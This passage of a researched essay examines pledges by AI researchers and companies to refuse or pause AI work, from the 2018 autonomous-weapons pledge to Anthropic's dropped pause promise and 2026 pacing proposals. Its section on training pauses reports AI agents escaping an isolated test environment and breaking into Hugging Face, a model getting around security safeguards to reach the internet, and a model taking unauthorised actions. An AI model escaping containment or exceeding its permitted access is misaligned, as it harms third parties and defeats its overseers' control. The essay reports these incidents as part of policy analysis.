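If a fifth of researchers withdraw and s and d are both 0.5, pay rises by about 20% and the amount of work done falls by about 10%, so companies replace half of the work they lost. These values are only illustrative, since there seem to be no good estimates of either for frontier AI research. The formulas are also approximations, and are most accurate when few researchers withdraw. If s and d stay constant as pay rises, the exact figures in this example are a 25% rise in pay and a 10.6% fall in work.

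In the short run s is probably well below 0.5. A PhD takes about five years, and few people have trained a very large model, because few companies can afford to let anyone try. Meta's offers in 2025 moved experts between companies but did not add to their number. If s is 0.1 and d stays at 0.5, pay rises by 33% and the work falls by 17%, so companies replace only about a sixth of the work they lost. Over several years more students would train for the work and s would rise, so a refusal slows research most at first.

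Companies may also be slow to cut hiring, which would mean a low d and make researchers who refuse easier to replace. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's figure of more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. A company earning that much can pay its researchers a third more rather than do without them. Its computing contracts give it another reason to keep hiring, because it has to pay for most of the chips whether or not it has the people to use them.

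The effect of a refusal also depends on whether it happens at one company or across the industry. If only Anthropic's researchers refuse, Anthropic can hire from OpenAI and Google, so it faces a much higher s than the industry as a whole. A walkout at one company might slow that company for a few months and mostly move researchers between companies. If researchers at every leading company had signed a pledge, replacing them would be much harder.

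Higher pay also makes the pledge harder to keep, because the 33% rise is available to everyone, including the people who have just withdrawn. It raises W, the gain from going back, by $1 million a year for someone who used to earn $3 million. If a pledge works better at first, companies will offer its signers more to break it.

### Who takes the jobs that others refuse

The formulas treat researchers as interchangeable, but the people who fill the empty posts may differ from those who left them. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber studied this in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, first circulated in 2020, using surveys, laboratory experiments and official labour-market data. Jobs that people regarded as immoral paid more, and the experiments indicated that the immorality itself was a cause. In the laboratory, participants who least minded acting immorally were the most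 likely to end up in immoral work. They also had a relative preference for real-world jobs that others considered immoral.

These findings suggest that if only some AI researchers refused, people with fewer scruples would do the work. Companies would lose staff who might have slowed a release or told outsiders about a danger. If replacing such staff on the 200-person secret project imagined earlier cut each person's chance of exposing it from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one person would expose it would fall from 87% to 33%.

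Some researchers who fear AI give this as their reason for staying. It is a serious reason, but someone with $33 million still to vest also has a financial motive to believe it. It is strongest for people who can point to decisions they have changed. If the fears are right, someone who mainly makes the next model more capable probably does more harm by staying than a less scrupulous replacement would, because the company would need months to find and train that replacement.

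The comparison with immoral work is limited because people disagree about whether building AI is wrong. Most of the people who replace researchers who refuse might be optimists with ordinary consciences who think the technology will cure diseases. They would be no more likely than their predecessors to hide an accident, but they might be slower to recognise a warning sign.

### Refusal when AI does more of the research

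Companies can also replace researchers with AI. Anthropic said its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

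These are the companies' own measurements, and both companies benefit from looking advanced. Writing code is only part of research, and much of that code is routine. Anthropic's 26% figure describes work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much they had led. OpenAI reported that people still set the research priorities and had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its system completed successfully.

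Anthropic let researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI abilities, examine internal data and interview staff. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI's own help was a large part of the reason. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI can't yet build its own successors without people.

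The replacement formulas count only human work, so they may overstate how much a refusal now reduces research. Suppose again that researchers withdraw and human work falls by 10%. If the 26% of research that Claude leads could continue unaffected, total research would fall by about 7.4%. If people still had to choose every project and check the result, it might fall by close to 10%. But Anthropic could also assign more work to Claude, which might make the fall smaller than either figure.

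For now, automation may increase the bargaining power of the people who remain essential. If AI writes most of the code, a company depends more on the few people who decide which experiments to run and can tell when a result is wrong. A hundred such people could agree on a pledge more easily than 5,000 employees, and replacing them by hiring from outside would be slow.

That advantage lasts only until AI can do their work too. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan succeeds, researchers who resign will barely slow the work, though they could still tell the public what they saw.

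## AI pledges made and withdrawn, 2015 to early 2026

In July 2015 more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. The signers did not promise to avoid weapons work themselves. Three years later some of them signed a pledge. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) notes that they had previously asked the United Nations to consider new rules, and were now promising for the first time not to develop such weapons themselves.

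### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against catastrophic risks, organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signers promise to take no part in developing, making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support such work by others. At the launch in Stockholm, the institute counted more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signers, including Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk (Future of Life Institute, 2018). *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) reports 274 organisations and 3,806 individuals by June 2022. The total has since passed 5,200.

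Most signers gave up very little because, like the Göttingen physicists in 1957, they were refusing work that nobody had asked them to do. University College London and the Swedish AI Society, for example, had no weapons business to lose, and a researcher who works on translation software is unlikely to get an offer from an arms company.

Nobody seems to have checked systematically what the signers did afterwards. Musk is one of the few whose companies have since come close to the work the pledge rules out. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI, his AI company, had entered a Pentagon contest with a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Entering would breach the pledge only if the drones were meant to select and attack targets, in the pledge's words, "without human intervention". A person who gives a swarm one spoken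 order has arguably intervened, so a signer can build such a system and still claim to have kept the pledge.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google made its own, broader promise in June 2018, because its staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and dozens resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google said it would let the contract lapse, and a week later published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called them "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions (Coldewey, 2018, *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*). He also said Google would keep working with the military in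 areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue (AFP, 2018, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*).

Google gave up revenue by leaving Maven. Leaked company emails suggested that it had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Google kept its word, but Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took over much of the work, as people who use the replacement excuse would have predicted. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

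In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon data-storage contract that Detrick (2018) valued at $10 billion. Google said it withdrew because it couldn't be sure the contract would fit its AI principles and because it lacked some of the government certifications the work required (Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*). It added that it would have bid for parts of the contract if the Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers (Android Central, *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*).

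JEDI is therefore a weaker example of a promise kept than it first appears. Google might well have lost the bid, and the ten-year contract would have brought in $1 billion a year, or about 0.7% of its parent company's 2018 revenue. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and, in December 2022, divided a similar contract worth up to $9 billion among four companies, including Google, whose principles were still in force.

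### Why Google removed the promise

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the section of its principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had listed weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). It also removed the wording on surveillance, according to Fortune (2025). Hassabis, who had personally signed the 2018 pledge, was one of two executives who announced the new principles. His pledge covers only autonomous weapons, so the announcement did not break it, but his employer is now free to do work he has promised not to support.

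The privacy group EPIC accused Google of breaking its 2018 promise to limit military use of AI (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use*, 2025). Strictly speaking, Google withdrew the promise, because it changed the rule publicly and is not known to have built a weapon while the rule was in force. But Google had set no end date in 2018, and the employees who stayed because of the promise had no say in its removal.

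Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, gives several reasons for it. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and governments and international bodies had published their own standards. The executives also thought that democracies should win the "global competition" for leadership in AI and that companies should help support national security. The post promises to consider whether a project needs specially developed technology or relies on products anyone can buy. That distinction could matter a great deal, because an army that buys a general model may use it to help choose targets, even though nobody at Google designed it for that.

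The behaviour of Google's competitors fits the timing of the withdrawal better than rivalry with China does. OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. The post's passage on competition clearly refers to China without naming it, but the Chinese government had announced its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, a year before Google made the promise. Google did not argue that AI weapons had become less dangerous.

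Direct revenue can't have been much of a motive at first. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which for Google was less than 0.1% of a year's revenue. Google may have hoped for much larger contracts later, or for goodwill in Washington. But the penalty in the decision rule, L, had probably changed more than the gain, W. Google made the promise in 2018 because staff it could not easily replace were threatening to leave. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. The next month about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, but Google kept them.

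### How many researchers say they would refuse

Staff can hold a company to a promise like Google's only if enough of them are willing to refuse the work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. More than half strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Many said that if their own organisation took on work they opposed, they would avoid the project or complain to a manager, and a substantial minority said they would resign or threaten to.

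Fewer than one in five of the people invited to take the survey did so, and they may have cared more about ethics than the rest. People also risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would resign. At Google, about 4,000 people signed the Maven petition. If 40 resigned, the high end of press reports, that was about one for every hundred signatures. The comparison is a little unfair because the petition succeeded, so most signers never had to decide whether to resign.

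Later surveys suggest less resistance to military work in general. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questioned 160 American AI professionals and found that only about a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded projects. In 2022 the RAND Corporation reported that about a third of the engineers it surveyed at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. The three surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so they can't show whether opinion has shifted. None covered whether researchers would refuse to help build a more capable general model, which is the most important question for a halt.

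### The six-month letter of March 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is the best-known demand of its kind, but it bound nobody, and most signers had no work to pause because they couldn't have trained such a system.

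Critics attacked the letter within days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru and other researchers thought the letter distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Others said nobody could enforce it. In the following weeks, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued that a pause would benefit China, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything.

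Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. If that was true, OpenAI might have been able to promise a six-month pause without giving up much, but it did not promise one. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Meanwhile, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A company that believed this would expect to lose a lot from even a short pause if its rivals carried on.

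Musk's signature has become the standard example of hypocrisy. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he announced the company on 12 July. He was preparing to compete with the laboratories he was asking to pause, and a pause would have given him time to catch up. But even if we treat the letter as a promise, he probably kept to its terms. The six months ended in late September, and xAI's first model, released in November, was weaker than GPT-4 in the company's own tests. Musk said in July that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic.

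### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute released a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Wozniak, but none of the heads of the leading AI companies have.

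These conditions resemble those the gene-editing summit set in 2015, but a company that accepted them would have to give up its main goal. Like the 2023 letter, the statement calls for a halt but does not commit its signers to one, so a researcher could sign it and then train a larger model without breaking a promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic came closest to pledging a halt. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked a model's abilities to the safeguards it would need. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to install stronger protections against misuse and theft. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.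 According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Keeping it might have been extremely expensive. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion that month. If a long pause had cost Anthropic even a tenth of that value, the loss would have been $38 billion, nearly four times the value of the entire JEDI contract.

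Anthropic might also have had to pause soon. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He wrote in his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Anthropic would then have been expected to protect its models against theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

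Whether the change broke a promise depends on how people had read the policy. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. The first version also let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle.

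But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard safety promises from any AI laboratory as worthless. No model is known to have crossed a threshold without the required safeguards while the old policy applied, so the fairest description is that Anthropic withdrew the pledge before keeping it required a significant sacrifice.

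### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main argument, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

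Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results came in. The company had hoped crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Karnofsky thought that with evidence this ambiguous, a pause by Anthropic alone would look like a false alarm.

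Karnofsky's most revealing point is about incentives inside Anthropic, whose own staff decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, knowing that a yes might force a ruinous pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. The flu researchers who ended their pause in 2013 had also judged for themselves whether the conditions were met, with far less at stake. A pledge that is expensive to keep can thus fail without anyone deciding to break it, if the people who interpret the evidence also depend on the company's success.

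All this fits the commercial explanation, and Anthropic partly accepts it. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. But a company that wanted only profit and one that sincerely believed its presence made AI safer would both have dropped the promise. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They were unhappy about the change at first, but came to think that honestly withdrawing the commitment was better than keeping one nobody would follow.

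Other explanations have less support. The announcement doesn't mention China, and Karnofsky says only that some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also denies that the revision responded to a recent change in the risk or in the prospects for regulation. He had been pushing for the revision for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed.

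### What is left of the promise

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate the work of large research teams, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

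The second promise is a conditional pledge, and the word "all" makes it hard to trigger, because one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four competitors, and each independently had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all four could would be 0.7^4, or about 24%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they could. The first promise could apply whatever the others do, but AI companies have rarely been sure of a long lead.

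Anthropic now also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Williams and Freund welcome both, but worry that the company will largely be "grading its own homework". Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

### Promises that Anthropic kept

Anthropic did carry out one demanding part of the old policy. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards it called ASL-3, although it could not show that its new model was dangerous. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. To run them, the company had to change its production systems, handle complaints when they blocked innocent questions, and persuade the other companies that sell its models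 to use the classifiers too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy.

Anthropic describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, and they did not stop it from selling the model. It had also made the requirements easier to meet. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. On 14 May, about a week before it activated ASL-3, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard, arguing that such theft had little bearing on the risks the standard was meant to address. The argument may be sound, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much of the standard Anthropic would have met if that had required a delay.

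Anthropic faced a harder test in the same week that it dropped the promise to pause. The company barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it allow every lawful use, and threatened to cancel its contract, worth up to $200 million, and to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The threats concerned these bans, not the scaling policy, although Enterprise AI World's headline links them to the change in that policy. Anthropic refused to lift either ban. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label.

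The contract was small for a company with revenue of about $14 billion a year. The label was a more serious threat, because it could drive away customers that also worked for the military. Refusing also had some benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and many AI researchers, whom Anthropic needs to recruit, publicly supported its position. Dario Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, so he did not rule them out permanently. Even so, Anthropic kept a specific limit under direct pressure from the American government, without knowing how much it would lose. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, which it said contained similar limits.

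## Researchers and companies try to slow down, May to December 2026

In May 2026, three months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong proposed a pledge for AI researchers, whatever their employers decided. Each would agree to stop making AI more capable for some number of months, which the proposal left open, but only once enough colleagues across the leading companies had also agreed. The contributor had in mind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

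### A walkout that begins only when enough people have signed

A researcher who walks out alone loses pay, risks dismissal and probably slows the work very little. Under the proposed condition, signers would give up nothing until enough others had signed, and by then the stoppage would be large enough to matter. The author suspected that many researchers who worried about AI kept building it because they felt powerless by themselves. A website would publish the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies, so signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and make plans. Even if it never took effect, the author thought, a count of people prepared to make a personal sacrifice might impress governments more than another open letter.

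Stopping could mean taking unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research. Some of these options would cost a researcher far more than others. The researcher imagined earlier, whose shares vest at about $1.4 million a month, would lose about $4.2 million in a three-month walkout if vesting stopped, but almost nothing if the company agreed to let them move temporarily to safety research.

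The author expected several things to put people off signing. Employers might fire them, and some have no savings to live on. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might attract their government's attention as well as their employer's. The organisers would also have to check where signers worked without revealing their names, and the author knew of no risk-free way to do that.

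Anonymity would also weaken the pledge once it took effect. If colleagues did not know who had signed, a signer could keep working without losing anyone's respect, so the penalty L in the decision rule would be close to zero.

The length of the halt matters too. One commenter estimated that the companies least likely to cooperate were two to five months behind the leaders. On that estimate, the leaders might still be ahead after a two-month halt, but the other companies would overtake them during a year-long halt unless staff at those companies had joined it.

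The author did not intend to run the scheme and offered it to anyone who wanted to run it. Nobody seems to have launched it by early December 2026, so there is no count of how many researchers would sign.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

The companies were also discussing a collective halt. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic expected a pause by one laboratory to achieve much less, for much the same reasons as in February, according to a summary from Fudan University. It wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, with some way to verify that they had.

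In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. It says that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

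None of the signers promised to stop or slow any work. They asked for the means to arrange a slowdown, not for an immediate one. The AI Daily Brief reported that critics complained the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The complaint is fair to Amodei, who can postpone a training run, but less fair to a junior engineer who can only resign.

The statement is still relevant to the argument about money because the people with the most to gain from AI described the pressure themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

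### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon did stop alone, resigning from Anthropic in early September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. The value of what he gave up is not public. Anthropic's unvested stock units averaged about $4.5 million per employee at the prices when the company awarded them, so he may have forfeited millions of dollars, although a recent recruit could have held much less. The stock market listing ten weeks later would have multiplied the value of his units.

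One resignation removes very little labour from a company with more than 5,000 employees, but Coxon may have had more effect through publicity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a more cautious mood at OpenAI that month, after resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures about AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

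### Training pauses after AI agents escaped

In July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to a METR investigation cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training and was moving resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

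The August pause covered one stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. OpenAI stopped this work for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The pause slowed some development, but on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

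Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. The company kept selling its existing models and released a new one, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

In late September OpenAI began a broader pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped letting them use outside tools. An internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it does not seem to have announced when it did. The same month it decided not to release Astra's successor,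 which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but neither has published a figure for what these pauses cost. OpenAI's pause may have cost less than it appeared to, because chips that were not training a new model could have served paying customers. On 11 September, Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. There is no evidence that the shortage was why OpenAI paused later that month.

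These pauses also protected the companies. A model that breaks into other firms' computers can lead to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so even a company that cared only about profit might have stopped until it understood what had gone wrong. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the shelved model, because OpenAI's own tests had found the problem before the public could use it, though a bad release would also have been expensive.

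### Amodei's September essay and his rivals' replies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarised its three proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): companies should give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments should work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States should seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

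OpenAI's leaders had been saying similar things. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on 6 September for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories had common safety standards. Three days later, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described the company's appeal for a slower race in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Sam Altman had also told staff he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

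Altman replied to Amodei the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). He promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public. None of them named a model they would delay or a date when they would stop.

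The promise about evaluators was specific enough to check, and the companies seem to have kept it only in part. In the critical commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but not given them the full access of an employee. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and supervising outsiders is expensive and annoying. If this is right, the two companies narrowed a modest, voluntary promise within three months, when keeping it in full proved more burdensome than they had expected.

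### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A conditional pledge between companies may be illegal, because antitrust law exists largely to prevent competitors from agreeing to compete less. When rivals agree to produce less, American courts often rule the agreement illegal without asking whether it had good effects, because customers end up paying more or getting less. Companies that each slow down for their own reasons make no such agreement.

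On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim the companies made an illegal deal to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs cite the replies of 12 September as evidence of the deal and trace its beginnings to the July statement, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety, but object to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

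The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed. Four executives endorsed the same idea on one day, which looks coordinated, but they did so in public and didn't settle who would slow down or by how much. The July statement is even weaker evidence because its signers were asking for government action, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby together. No court is known to have ruled on the case by early December.

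A real agreement would carry more legal risk than these vague statements. American engineers once had a rule against bidding against one another on price. They argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Plaintiffs would probably cite the decision against companies that agreed to delay their models, although judges have been more tolerant of technical safety standards that leave firms free to compete.

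Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). He may be right about sharing safety methods, but companies that pledged together to halt research would currently risk legal action for making the pledge and face no legal penalty for breaking it.

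### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a limit that companies could measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested tracking how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

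log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, using natural logarithms, as is usual. On OpenAI's main test, which uses the company's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

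He wants developers to commit not to cross common limits, based on this score and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He did not propose 0.70 as the limit. If the companies did choose it, they would give up nothing at first, because OpenAI's published scores have not reached it. They would give something up only when they could train a better model and had to hold back.

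Pachocki himself acknowledges that companies test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that training a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its abilities without changing its score. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly better than GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

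The proposal also lacks the details that would make it a pledge. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki did not define the milestone or name anyone to decide when companies had reached it. Altman endorsed the idea, but no rival had accepted a limit when it appeared. Making the proposal did put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because the scores it published give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. The scores also cover a newer model, GPT-6.2, and an unreleased one beyond it. OpenAI may have trained both before the September pause, but it had clearly not fallen far behind.

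### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

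Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up more than a third of a four-month lead if rivals kept going. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that it was moving many researchers to safety work. But it had already released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its stock market listing, and it kept selling them. A sceptical blogger observes in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic had released on schedule what it planned to sell that quarter.

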